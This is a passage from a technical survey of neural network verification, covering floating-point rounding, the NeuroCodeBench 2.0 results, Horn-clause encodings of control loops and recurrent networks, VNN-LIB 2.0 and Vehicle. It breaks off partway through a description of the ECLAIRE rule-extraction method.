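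Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example with the activation function SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1). Over the reals, it always increases with x, but in 32-bit arithmetic it can decrease. It returns 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 for x = 15.00000286. The second denominator, 16.00000286, rounds up to about 16.0000038, which outweighs the increase in the numerator.

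The order of operations also affects the result. In 32-bit floats, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. ONNX, a common file format for exchanging networks, does not necessarily fix the order, so one file can produce different outputs on different machines. Manino and colleagues cite earlier work in which such discrepancies invalidated many of the proofs that ReLU verifiers produce.

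ReLU verifiers also round in their own calculations. α,β-CROWN, for example, computes its bounds with 32-bit or 64-bit floats. A clause solver that uses exact fractions avoids this second source of error, but its clauses still describe the idealised network.

### Reasoning about every bit

A verifier can account for rounding by treating each float as a vector of 32 bits and each operation as a logic circuit over those bits. The circuit for addition shifts one fraction so that the exponents match, adds the fractions, and then shifts and rounds the result. A SAT solver then searches for input bits that violate the property.

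These circuits are large. To multiply two floats, a circuit multiplies two 24-bit numbers, which are the stored fractions with an implicit leading 1. This takes 24 × 24 = 576 products of single bits, plus the adders that combine them. A layer of 50 neurons with 50 inputs performs 2,500 multiplications, or about 1.4 million single-bit products. Many of these can be removed because the weights are constants and some of their bits are 0. In linear real arithmetic, the same layer needs only 50 equations. Farkas' lemma, which clause solvers use to compute interpolants, does not apply to the circuits.

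Verifying floating-point code is a finite problem, so it is decidable for any activation function with a fixed implementation. A single 32-bit input has about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all, but two inputs have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations.

The C99 standard leaves the accuracy of functions such as tanh to each implementation, so a verifier has to account for the mathematical library the program will use. ReLU avoids this problem because it needs only a comparison.

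### The NeuroCodeBench experiments

Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0 to test software verifiers on neural network code. It contains 912 C programs, of which 450 satisfy their property and 462 violate it. The programs range from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. A typical program takes arbitrary floats as inputs, assumes the precondition, runs the network and calls an error function if the output violates the postcondition. The verifier must decide whether the program can reach that call.

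The researchers knew the right answers in advance. For mathematical functions and networks with one input, they tried every relevant 32-bit value. They built other networks to have a known answer, for instance by encoding a logical formula they had generated to be solvable or unsolvable.

Two categories came from the 2022 edition of VNN-COMP. For these, the researchers reran the published counterexamples on the C code and dropped 2 of the 208 violated properties because none of their counterexamples still worked. The 125 properties listed as true in these categories were proved over the real numbers, so rounding could in principle make some of them false in the C code.

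Eight verifiers ran with the settings their developers had chosen for the 2024 software verification competition. Each had 900 seconds of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program:

| Tool | Correct proofs | Correct violations | Wrong proofs | False alarms | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
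| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the tools answered 11 percent of the problems correctly and 3 percent incorrectly. CBMC solved the most, but about a quarter of its verdicts were false alarms. Among the tools that made no errors, ESBMC solved the most. The researchers all help develop ESBMC, though they ran the competition version unchanged.

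Many false alarms came from calls to mathematical library functions. CBMC often lets such a function return any float, or any float in a plausible range, and then finds a violation that the real function could never cause. Supplying the MUSL library's C code for these functions reduced CBMC's false alarms from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5. CBMC also raised 24 false alarms on networks that use only ReLU, so the library functions do not account for all of them. Running those networks on the inputs CBMC reported produced no violation.

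PeSCo's ten wrong proofs are more serious, because they declare faulty networks safe. All ten concern ReLU networks that encode logical formulas.

The results by category show how quickly the difficulty grows:

| Category | Problems | Solved by CBMC | Solved by ESBMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 69 | 72 |
| Activation functions | 57 | 23 | 27 |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 22 | 25 |
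| Networks with bounded sensitivity to inputs | 108 | 55 | 16 |
| ReLU networks encoding logical formulas | 96 | 41 | 16 |
| Networks approximating a polynomial | 96 | 45 | 6 |
| Hopfield (recurrent) networks | 80 | 36 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, from VNN-COMP | 296 | 80 | 0 |
| Probability density, from VNN-COMP | 35 | 0 | 0 |

The single layers have only 2 to 10 dimensions. ESBMC solved 38 of the 711 problems about whole networks. The other six tools solved none of the 331 problems from VNN-COMP, whose networks have 64 to 512 neurons.

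ESBMC can be compared roughly with ReLU verifiers on the networks that encode formulas. It solved every problem with 5 variables and four of those with 8, but beyond that it ran out of time or memory. In VNN-COMP 2026, four ReLU verifiers solved all 100 problems of a similar kind, with up to 100 variables. The problems and hardware differed, and the ReLU verifiers did not have to model rounding, so the gap does not measure the search algorithms alone.

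Progress since then has been uneven. Manino and colleagues ran nine yearly versions of ESBMC on the same 912 programs. The 2022 version gave 234 wrong proofs, mostly because of a faulty implementation of k-induction, a method for proving properties of loops. Nobody noticed until the first NeuroCodeBench appeared in 2023. The 2024 version gave no wrong answers. The 2025 version solved 231 problems but gave ten wrong proofs, and the 2026 version solved 114 with no errors.

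### Horn clauses among the software verifiers

None of the eight tools works by translating programs into Horn clauses. CBMC and ESBMC use bounded model checking: they unroll the loops and turn the whole program into one logical formula. Pinaka uses symbolic execution. CPAchecker and UAutomizer are the most similar to Horn clause solvers, because they can refine abstractions with interpolants, as Eldarica does. Their low totals are weak evidence about how well that method works. CPAchecker, for example, stopped with an error on 318 programs, often because it did not support a function in the code.

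Korn, Hornix and Thorn translate C programs into Horn clauses. Korn (Ernst, 2023) runs clause solvers such as Z3 and Eldarica alongside random sampling, which can find counterexamples with little computation. All three tools took part in SV-COMP (2026), the annual software verification competition.

Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, explain the scoring. A correct proof earns 2 points and a correct violation 1, while a false alarm costs 16 and a wrong proof 32. The time limit is 15 minutes per program. SV-COMP lists these scores for two of its categories:

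| Tool | Uses Horn clauses | Loops (maximum 1,319) | Floating point (maximum 2,371) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESBMC-kind | No | 731 | 1,009 |
| Korn | Yes | 730 | Did not run |
| Thorn | Yes | 698 | 0 |
| Hornix | Yes | 290 | Did not run |

Korn and Thorn came close to ESBMC on programs with loops, so the clause approach works for ordinary software. On floating-point programs, ESBMC scored highest of all the tools, while the clause-based tools either scored zero or did not take part.

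Manino's *NeuroCodeBench 2.0* places the neural network programs in the floating-point category, whose published scores combine them with the other programs there. The category also seems to omit some of them, since it has 429 programs with a violation and the benchmark has 462. ESBMC's first place in the category is therefore consistent with its 114 correct answers on the 912 neural network programs.

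### One program path per phase pattern

Software verifiers also struggle with the number of paths through a network's code. Each ReLU is an if-statement, so each combination of active and inactive ReLUs is a separate path. In *Neural Network Verification with DSE*, Böing, Howar and colleagues explored these paths with *dynamic symbolic execution*, which runs a program on symbols instead of numbers and collects the conditions for taking each branch. If the conditions along a path contradict each other, no input can follow it, so the tool drops the path and all its continuations.

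A network with 19 ReLUs had 2¹⁹ = 524,288 paths, and listing them all before checking any was infeasible. Checking after every layer, with many paths in parallel, worked best because a contradiction in an early layer rules out every longer path that starts the same way.

A second network had 38 ReLUs, which allow about 275 billion combinations. Finding all the feasible paths took 15 hours, and checking a simple property on them took another 5 minutes and 25 seconds. The SMT solver MathSAT checked the same property in 43 minutes without listing the paths first, and Z3 took more than five days.

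The list of paths can be reused, so the 15 hours could be worthwhile for someone with many properties to check. If every property took as long as this one, listing the paths would be faster overall than MathSAT from the 24th property onwards. The method corresponds to the phase-pattern encoding, with impossible patterns removed layer by layer. It is still far from practical for the 300-ReLU networks of ACAS Xu.

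### Counterexamples close to the limit

Rounding also makes it harder to decide whether a counterexample is genuine. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance. For the network |x₁ − x₂|, a tolerance of 0.0001 would admit the inputs x₁ = 1.0001 and x₂ = 0, whose output exceeds 1 and so appears to refute the true property y ≤ 1. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and both answers would count as correct.

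Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026. The inputs must meet the precondition exactly. The organisers run the network on them with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks, and check the output:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that reported a proof loses points.
- If the output violates the property only with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the counterexample goes into a separate class. It earns full points but does not count against a tool that reported a proof.

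If a tool calculates an output of 1.00002 for some input but ONNX Runtime returns 0.99999, the new rule puts this counterexample in the second class, and another tool's proof of y ≤ 1 also stands. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference output is itself rounded, so a case very close to the limit could change class on other software or hardware.

Near a limit, a proof about the real-valued network and a counterexample from a particular program on a particular machine can therefore both be correct. A verdict of "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable" is reliable for the deployed system only when the outputs differ from the limit by more than the rounding error.

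The same problem affects derivations from Horn clauses. A solver for real arithmetic may return an input such as 0.1, which a 32-bit float cannot represent exactly. The nearest float is slightly larger, so if the precondition is x ≤ 0.1, the rounded input fails it. One has to choose a float that meets the precondition and rerun the network on it to check whether the output still violates the safety property.

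### How much this says about clause solvers

None of these experiments ran a Horn clause solver and a ReLU verifier on the same networks, so they provide no direct comparison. The NeuroCodeBench results probably understate how well solvers would do on clauses over the reals, because the tools tested had to model every bit and often failed on unsupported C functions. A clause solver working on the exact encoding would have neither problem.

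The study by Böing and colleagues is closer to that setting and less encouraging. Z3 took five days, even though the version used was released five years after the Reluplex experiments. Spacer would, however, send Z3 smaller queries. MathSAT took 43 minutes, which shows that the choice of underlying solver can make a large difference.

For clauses over floats, the results from software verifiers are a better guide, because a Horn solver would have to handle the same circuits as CBMC and ESBMC and also find a formula over bits for every layer.

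## Recurrent networks and control loops: what recursive clauses can state

For a single evaluation of a network, one SMT query can express anything that Horn clauses can. A controller, however, runs its network repeatedly, for a number of steps that isn't known in advance. Recursive clauses let a solver search for an invariant that proves such a system safe for any number of steps.

### Three clauses for a loop

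Let s be the state of a system, such as the positions and speeds of two aircraft. The network maps s to an action a, and the environment turns s and a into the next state s′. Three clauses state that the system never reaches a bad state:

```
R(s)   ← init(s)                              (initial states)
R(s′)  ← R(s) ∧ net(s, a) ∧ env(s, a, s′)     (one step)
false  ← R(s) ∧ bad(s)                        (bad states)
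```

Only R is unknown, and net stands for the exact arithmetic of the network. As in the program example, a solution for R is a loop invariant, also called an *inductive invariant*, that excludes every bad state. The environment can be uncertain, and if env allows a different s′ for each wind speed between two limits, the invariant has to cover all of them.

If each layer of the network has its own predicate, those predicates also have to carry s, because env still needs it.

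A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show the difficulty. It feeds its output back as its next input:

```
x′ = 0.5·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(−x)
```

The value x starts between 0 and 1, and the property is that x never exceeds 1. The clauses are:

```
R(x)   ← 0 ≤ x ≤ 1
R(x′)  ← R(x) ∧ relu(x, h₁) ∧ relu(−x, h₂) ∧ x′ = 0.5h₁ + 3h₂
false  ← R(x) ∧ x > 1
```

The obvious candidate for R, the property x ≤ 1 itself, satisfies the initial and query clauses but not the step clause. The formula allows x = −1, although the real system never reaches it, and at that value the second neuron outputs 1 and x′ is 3.

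Adding a lower bound solves the problem. If 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, the second neuron outputs 0, so x′ = 0.5x, which lies between 0 and 0.5. The formula 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 therefore satisfies all three clauses and proves the property for any number of steps.

Any lower bound from −1/3 to 0 works, because a negative x becomes −3x, which is at most 1 as long as x ≥ −1/3. Property-directed reachability would find such a bound by working backwards. A value above 1 can come only from x > 2, which is already bad, or from x < −1/3. No initial value is negative and no step produces a negative number, so the solver can block x < −1/3 and stop.

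### Unrolling proves a fixed number of steps

The alternative to recursion is *unrolling*, which copies the network k times, connects each copy's output to the next copy's input, and checks the result with a single SMT query. In the example, 50 copies contain 100 neurons. If the query is unsatisfiable, x stays at or below 1 for 50 steps, but it could still exceed 1 at step 51.

That gap can hide a real failure. Suppose x starts between 0 and 0.5 and the network computes x′ = 1.01·ReLU(x). From 0.5, x grows by 1 percent per step and first exceeds 1 at step 70, so a check of 69 steps would find nothing wrong.

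Bounded checks can sometimes prove an unbounded property. *k-induction* assumes that the property holds in k consecutive states and proves it for the next one. Two states are enough for the original example. The network never outputs a negative number, so if x ≤ 1 holds in two consecutive states, the second lies between 0 and 1 and the next is at most 0.5. The lower bound follows from the network and does not have to be stated separately. For other systems no k works, and a proof still needs a formula stronger than the property.

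### Why no solver can settle every loop

In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) consider agents whose networks and environments are piecewise linear. Verifying a property of these agents is decidable for a fixed number of steps but undecidable in general when the number is not fixed. In the fixed case, the number of variables in the constraints grows only linearly with the number of steps. Bollig covers the related undecidable problem of whether a recurrent network accepts at least one input sequence.

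The underlying reason is that a loop around a ReLU network can simulate a counter machine, a very simple computer that stores whole numbers in counters and can only add 1, subtract 1, and test whether a counter is 0. The network can compute the addition and subtraction because they are affine. It can test for 0 with ReLU(1 − c), which, for a whole number c ≥ 0, is 1 if c is 0 and 0 otherwise. Two counters are enough to run any program, though very slowly. If the bad state is "the program has halted", the three clauses are satisfiable exactly when the program runs forever, and no algorithm can decide that for every program.

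The undecidability limits proofs of safety more than the search for counterexamples. If a bad state is reachable, it is reachable in a finite number of steps, so unrolling one step at a time eventually finds it, but no procedure can confirm that every safe system is safe.

A system can also be safe without having any invariant in the solver's language. The following network rotates a point (x, y) around the origin:

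```
x′ = 0.6x − 0.8y
y′ = 0.8x + 0.6y
```

ReLU networks can compute this rotation because z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z). Let the point start at (1, 0), and let a state be bad if x ≥ 2. Rotation preserves the distance from the origin, so x never exceeds 1 and the system is safe. The quadratic invariant x² + y² = 1 proves safety, but no invariant expressible in linear real arithmetic does.

The reason is that the angle of rotation is not a rational fraction of a full turn, so the point never returns to an earlier position and over time comes arbitrarily close to every point on its circle. An invariant cannot contain any point farther than 2 from the origin, since repeated rotation would carry that point to x ≥ 2. Within this limit, a linear formula can describe only a finite union of polygons, line segments and points. The points of such a shape farthest from the origin are corners, of which there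 are finitely many. Each step would have to carry every farthest corner to another farthest corner, so some corner would eventually return to its starting position, which is impossible under this rotation.

A sound solver that searches only for linear formulas can answer neither "satisfiable" nor "unsatisfiable" here. Eldarica would keep adding candidate formulas, each of which removes one false alarm but leaves a longer one. Spacer would keep raising its limit on derivation depth. Both would continue until they timed out or returned "unknown".

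The user can then switch to a theory with multiplication, which is harder for solvers, or re-examine the system. If every step also moves the point 1 percent closer to the origin, a linear invariant exists. A nearly regular 24-sided polygon works, because the largest circle inside it has more than 99 percent of the radius of the circle through its corners, so each step maps the polygon into itself. Controllers that damp disturbances are therefore better candidates for this method than systems that only preserve a quantity. Even so, this two-dimensional invariant needs about two dozen inequalities.

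### Networks with memory

A recurrent neural network contains a loop because it stores some neurons' values in memory units and uses them in the next evaluation, which is useful for processing speech or text. In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) aim to verify such networks without unrolling them, because unrolling multiplies the network's size by the number of steps, which can be in the hundreds for speaker recognition.

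Their running example has one memory unit m, which starts at 0. At each step the network reads an input x between −3 and 3, outputs v = ReLU(m + x), and stores v as the new m. The property is that the output stays below 16 for the first five steps. It fails without the time limit, since six inputs of 3 in a row give an output of 18. In clause form, the unknown predicate therefore needs the time t as an argument:

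```
M(t, m)   ← t = 1 ∧ m = 0
M(t′, v)  ← M(t, m) ∧ −3 ≤ x ≤ 3 ∧ relu(m + x, v) ∧ t′ = t + 1
false     ← M(t, m) ∧ −3 ≤ x ≤ 3 ∧ relu(m + x, v) ∧ t ≤ 5 ∧ v ≥ 16
```

The formula t ≥ 1 ∧ m ≤ 3(t − 1) is a solution. The memory can grow by at most 3 per step, so the output is at most 3t, or 15 at step five.

Jacoby and her colleagues' method relies on the same bound, m ≤ 3(t − 1), but does not use clauses. It turns the memory unit into an ordinary input, adds another input for t, and restricts both by the bound. An ordinary ReLU verifier can check the resulting feed-forward network, which is only one neuron larger than the original. The verifier also has to confirm that the bound is an invariant. The method generates candidate bounds from fixed templates and strengthens or weakens them when a check fails. Jacoby and her colleagues report that, with Marabou as the verifier, the method was orders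 of magnitude faster than unrolling on speaker-recognition networks.

A clause solver could search for the invariant instead, and its formulas could be more general than the templates, which bound each memory unit separately as a function of time. As the |x₁ − x₂| network illustrates, separate bounds can fail where a formula relating two neurons succeeds, and a clause solver could look for such a formula. Marabou would be harder to replace, since a clause solver would have to use a general SMT solver in its place.

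Hosseini and colleagues check a wider range of properties, including whether an agent eventually reaches its target and then stays there long enough. They combine unrolling, a search for inductive invariants, and a search for *lassos*, which are runs that return to an earlier state and so can repeat forever. They solve the resulting constraints with either bound propagation through time, which is fast but approximate, or an exact encoding for an integer-programming solver. On standard reinforcement-learning environments, their tools were faster than the earlier state of the art on every bounded problem, by up to a factor of ten, and also verified some unbounded properties.

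The three loop clauses can state that the agent always stays in a safe region, because any violation is a finite run and therefore a derivation. They can't by themselves state that the agent eventually reaches its target, because an agent that never reaches it produces no finite run that proves the failure. Properties of this kind require extensions to the clauses, as do games between a controller and its environment.

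*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks via Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, March 2026) computes the exact reachable states of loops in which one recurrent network models a physical system and another controls it. It represents sets of states as hybrid zonotopes, which are described by linear equations over continuous variables between −1 and 1 and binary variables equal to −1 or 1. Each ReLU whose phase is undecided adds one binary variable, four continuous variables and three equations. The method can compute either every state reachable from the initial states at step t or every initial state that leads to an unsafe region.

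The user can cap the number of binary variables. The method then encodes the ReLUs with the largest triangles exactly and replaces the others with their triangle approximations. For a neuron whose sum lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the triangle's area is −l·u/2, so neurons with ranges that extend far on both sides of zero take priority.

The main example is small. Two carts are connected by springs and dampers, and the two networks have 4 and 8 memory units. Only 9 ReLUs were undecided by step 5, the last step Zhang and Xu computed. They also chose an unsafe region and calculated which initial states would reach it at step 5.

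Safety here means safety within a fixed number of steps, so an SMT query could answer the same yes-or-no question without recursion. A clause solver could also look for an invariant that holds for all time. But it would be a poor substitute for the backward analysis, because a derivation shows only one initial state that leads to an unsafe state, while Zhang and Xu compute all such initial states for the chosen step.

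### Networks inside programs

Many networks run inside ordinary software. Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks*, analyse C programs that call a network. In the Racetrack benchmark they use, a vehicle moves on a grid with obstacles. On each pass through a loop, the program gives the network the vehicle's state, receives an acceleration, and moves the vehicle. The loop runs for at most 50 steps, and in some versions random noise occasionally sets the acceleration to zero.

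The program and the network in this system are hard to verify separately. Analysing the program with no limits on the network's output cannot rule out a crash, and analysing the network with no limits on its input means covering situations that never occur on the track. Christakis and her co-authors have two existing tools exchange results during the analysis. The program analyser Crab calculates which inputs can reach the network, a network analyser calculates which outputs are then possible, and Crab continues with those outputs.

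How Crab represents the network's possible moves can decide the outcome of the analysis. Suppose the network can return only 1 and 7 out of eight moves numbered 0 to 7. If Crab can store only a single interval, it has to record every move from 1 to 7, including five that the network never makes. This was too imprecise on Racetrack, so Christakis and colleagues switched to a representation that can store several separate intervals.

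The evaluation covered 26 variants of the benchmark, with each starting position analysed separately. On the track used as the main illustration, the analysis proved that the vehicle reaches the goal without crashing from most starting positions. A different network analyser gave almost the same results.

A clause solver could replace Crab and find new formulas during the analysis, whereas Crab uses a representation chosen beforehand. In principle, the same clauses could include the network's arithmetic, and the solver would then find the network's inputs, its outputs and the loop invariant together. For a network of realistic size, it would be more sensible to analyse the network with a specialised tool and pass the results to the clause solver.

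### Safety for all time in continuous systems

A car moves continuously between its controller's decisions, so differential equations describe its motion. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) proves safety over unlimited time for such systems. Differential dynamic logic is a logic for programs that mix ordinary instructions with differential equations, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X supports it.

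Their example is a cruise control that must never hit the car in front. The proof has three stages:

1. An expert describes a *control envelope*, a set of rules that allows many different accelerations in each situation. Full braking is always allowed, and other choices are allowed when there is enough distance. The expert proves in KeYmaera X that any controller obeying the rules avoids a collision forever. The proof includes a loop invariant.
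2. A tool converts the envelope into a formula stating which accelerations are acceptable for a given distance and speed.
3. A network verifier proves that, in every state satisfying the invariant, the network's output satisfies this formula.

The third stage concerns only one evaluation of the network, but the conclusion holds for a trip of any length because all reasoning about time happens in the first stage, which does not involve the network.

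The formulas usually contain products of variables. For example, losing a relative speed v by braking at a rate B takes a distance of v²/(2B). Most network verifiers accept only linear constraints, so Teuber and his colleagues built a tool, N³V, that splits a polynomial query into linear ones and treats the remaining regions exactly. They applied it to cruise control, steering, and airborne collision avoidance. For collision avoidance, they proved safety for all time in some scenarios and listed every region of counterexamples in others. The tools they compared it with follow the loop step by step and could not guarantee safety for all time because their approximation errors accumulate.

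Clauses over linear real arithmetic cannot replace the first stage, because they cannot express differential equations or quadratic formulas. One could approximate the motion by discrete steps and require more distance than is physically necessary, so that linear inequalities suffice. The proof would then hold for the approximation, and someone would still have to show that the real car never behaves worse. The work by Teuber and colleagues also depends on an expert who already knows a safe envelope. Such envelopes exist for cruise control and aircraft, but not for every use of a network.

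### What VNN-LIB can and cannot state

Most ReLU verifiers, including those in VNN-COMP, read problems written in VNN-LIB. Version 1.0 is a small subset of the language that SMT solvers use. In a VNN-LIB file, X_0, X_1 and so on are the network's inputs, and Y_0, Y_1 and so on are its outputs. The file lists the conditions that a counterexample has to meet, and the network is in a separate ONNX file.

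Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, criticise this format on four counts:

- It can express only one network at a time, and no conditions on hidden neurons.
- It has no abbreviations. Robustness around one image takes a single line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.
- It has no formal definition, so nobody can prove that a tool interprets it correctly.
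- It cannot refer to a dataset, although many properties concern the surroundings of every image in one.

Version 2.0 addresses the first and third complaints. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) define its grammar, types and meaning, and check them for consistency in the proof assistant Agda. A specification file now declares each network with the shape and number type of its inputs and outputs. It can declare several networks and state that two of them are the same network file (`equal-to`), which is useful for comparing two runs of one network. It can also state that two networks share a structure but not their weights (`isomorphic-to`), which is useful for comparing a network before and after retraining. A verifier can use either statement to transfer bounds from one copy to the other.

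If a file declares inputs of type `float32`, the verifier must respect 32-bit arithmetic, including its rounding. If the type is `real`, the verifier may ignore rounding. The standard doesn't allow types to be mixed, so even adding a 16-bit float to a 32-bit one is an error.

ONNX has no formal definition and changes often. Roy and her colleagues therefore list what any network format must supply, such as its number types and the function each network computes, and define VNN-LIB in terms of that list, so a new version of ONNX does not require a new version of VNN-LIB.

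The new language can check an invariant for the two-neuron loop. Apart from the line with the version number, the file would be:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (or (< Y[0] 0.0) (> Y[0] 1.0)))
```

The VNN-LIB query describes an x between 0 and 1 whose successor lies outside that range. If the query is unsatisfiable, this proves that no step leaves the invariant. The user must supply the invariant 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, because VNN-LIB cannot ask for an unknown formula. VNN-LIB also has no recursion, so declaring k equal networks and connecting them only unrolls the loop for k steps.

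Adoption has been quick. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 was also provided in the new language. The tools could process most of these files and fell back on version 1.0 when a file contained something they did not support. The organisers plan to use only version 2.0 from 2027.

### Vehicle: from a network property to a whole system

*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) presents a language for joining a proof about a network to a proof about the program around it. The example is a car that drives along a straight road, 6 metres wide, in a changing crosswind. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 metres. The network receives the current and previous sensor readings, s′ and s, and returns a change a in the car's sideways velocity. The claim is that the car never leaves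 the road.

A person proves in Agda that the car stays on the road with any controller that keeps a + 2s′ − s between −1.25 and 1.25 whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre. Vehicle translates this condition from metres into the numbers the network works with. Marabou then checks that the trained network satisfies the translated condition.

The translation deals with what Daggitt and his co-authors call the *embedding gap*. The network receives numbers from 0 to 1 instead of positions from −4 to 4 metres, so 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. One of the two queries that Vehicle generates contains the inequality 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75, which is hard to recognise as a statement about a car. Engineers can read and check the version in metres. Vehicle also generates a training objective from the same source, so the network can be trained to satisfy the property that Marabou later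 checks.

Horn clauses can state the whole problem at once. Let w be the wind speed, p the position and v the sideways velocity, and let the car start at rest in the centre of the road with no wind:

```
C(w, p, v, s)      ← w = 0 ∧ p = 0 ∧ v = 0 ∧ s = 0
N(s′, s, a)        ← net(s′, s, a)
C(w′, p′, v′, s′)  ← C(w, p, v, s) ∧ N(s′, s, a)
                     ∧ −1 ≤ w′ − w ≤ 1 ∧ p′ = p + v + w′
                     ∧ −0.25 ≤ s′ − p′ ≤ 0.25 ∧ v′ = v + a
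false              ← C(w, p, v, s) ∧ (p < −3 ∨ p > 3)
```

Here net includes the conversion from metres. Both C and N are unknown. The formula for N has to describe the network well enough to show that the car stays on the road, and the condition from the Agda proof does that. A matching formula for C requires p to be between −3 and 3, s − p between −0.25 and 0.25, and p + v + w between −2 and 2.

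To check this, suppose that the formula holds before a step. The wind changes by at most 1, so p′ = p + v + w′ lies between −3 and 3, and both sensor readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre. The network's condition therefore applies. The new sum can be rewritten as

```
p′ + v′ + w′ = (a + 2s′ − s) − 2(s′ − p′) + (s − p)
```

and its three parts are at most 1.25, 0.5 and 0.25 in size, which add up to 2. The formula therefore holds again after the step. The limits fit the width of the road with nothing to spare.

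These formulas are linear, so a clause solver could in principle find both, whereas a Vehicle user has to supply the condition for the network and write the induction in Agda. The formula for N is the harder one to find because it has to be true of every weight in the network. If a person supplies that formula and a ReLU verifier confirms it, it can replace N. The remaining clauses then contain no network, only a few variables and simple inequalities, which clause solvers handle well.

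The languages differ mainly in how they treat repetition and in who has to find the invariant:

| | VNN-LIB 1.0 | VNN-LIB 2.0 | Vehicle | Horn clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks per specification | One | Several | Several | Several |
| Location of the weights | ONNX file | ONNX files | Separate network files | In the clauses |
| Unlimited repetition | No | No | Through a proof in Agda | Through recursion |
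| Source of the invariant | Not applicable | Not applicable | The user | The solver |

VNN-LIB and Vehicle have an advantage over clauses because they refer to the network file that engineers use. A set of clauses instead contains a copy of the network, including its weights, and the program that makes the copy could introduce an error.

### Is specification a programming-language problem?

Cordeiro and his co-authors argue that research on network verification has concentrated on faster algorithms and neglected the languages that connect a proof to the real system. They describe several ways this connection can fail. Engineers often train a network for one version of a property and verify another. The deployed code can also differ from the ONNX copy that the verifier checks, because of rounding, parallel execution, and algorithms that may vary between machines. One study they cite found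 that repeating the same training run on another platform changed accuracy by 2.9 percent. Finally, proving a property of the network alone establishes little about the system unless somebody also proves what the system requires of the network.

They say a complete solution would offer five things: a precise meaning for specifications, support for the embedding gap, agreement with the deployed implementation, proofs that an independent program can check, and a link to training. No existing tool offers all five, and some leading verifiers offer none. Their ideal is a single language whose type system can express the training code, the network and its properties. They consider this a distant goal and for now suggest formal interfaces between existing tools, each with a precise statement of what it guarantees.

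Developers of Vehicle and of CAISAR, a similar platform, co-wrote the paper, so they have an interest in its conclusion. Still, the failures they describe are real, and a faster verifier would not fix them. But Vehicle passes its queries to Marabou, so a query too hard for Marabou remains too hard however well the user phrases it.

Horn clauses meet some of the five demands. They have a precise meaning, and a solution is a proof that an SMT solver can check one clause at a time. They can include simple conversions, such as metres to normalised inputs. They don't help with training, and they match the deployed code only if they model its rounding. An engineer also wouldn't want to write thousands of weights into clauses by hand. Cordeiro and colleagues want people to write specifications in a readable language and leave the rest to a compiler, which could output Horn clauses, among other formats,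 for the parts of a system that contain loops.

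## Clauses from extracted rules: the driving-simulator experiment

An exact encoding copies every weight of a network into the clauses. In *Practical Analysis of Neural Networks Using Constraints Solving*, Beyene and Sahu (2022) extracted if-then rules from a driving network and gave a clause solver those rules instead of the weights. This is the only published experiment that uses Horn clauses to verify a neural network.

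### From rules to clauses

The method runs three programs in sequence. A rule extractor turns the trained network into if-then rules. A translator written in Java works through each rule from the top down, introduces auxiliary predicates and outputs clauses. An off-the-shelf solver then looks for a solution to the clauses. Beyene and Sahu don't name the extractor or the solver, but they cite a review of extraction methods and a paper about a solver called E-HSF.

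They also print none of the generated clauses. A rule such as "if the gap is at most 4 metres and the speed is above 3, set the desired speed to 1" could become

```
Move(g, s, p) ← State(g, s) ∧ g ≤ 4 ∧ s > 3 ∧ p = 1
```

The clause compares variables with constants and contains no weights or ReLUs, so the size of the problem depends on the number of rules, not the number of neurons.

### Rule extraction and fidelity

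Hailesilassie's review, *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2016), sorts methods by how they use the network. *Decompositional* methods derive rules for single neurons or layers and combine them, *pedagogical* methods learn rules only from the network's inputs and outputs, and *eclectic* methods mix the two approaches. Only one of the 14 methods it lists, DeepRED, targets networks with many hidden layers. *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (2025) adds that the early methods often approximate the network unfaithfully and scale poorly with depth.

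ECLAIRE, a newer decompositional method, was the first to handle deep networks of any architecture in polynomial time. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, describe it for networks that sort inputs into classes. It needs a set of sample inputs and has four steps:

1. Run the network on every sample, and record the resulting class and the values in each hidden layer.
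2. For each hidden layer, learn a decision tree that predicts the network's class from the layer's values. Each path through the tree gives a rule, such as "if neuron 3 is above 0.7 and neuron 5 is at most 0.2, then class A".
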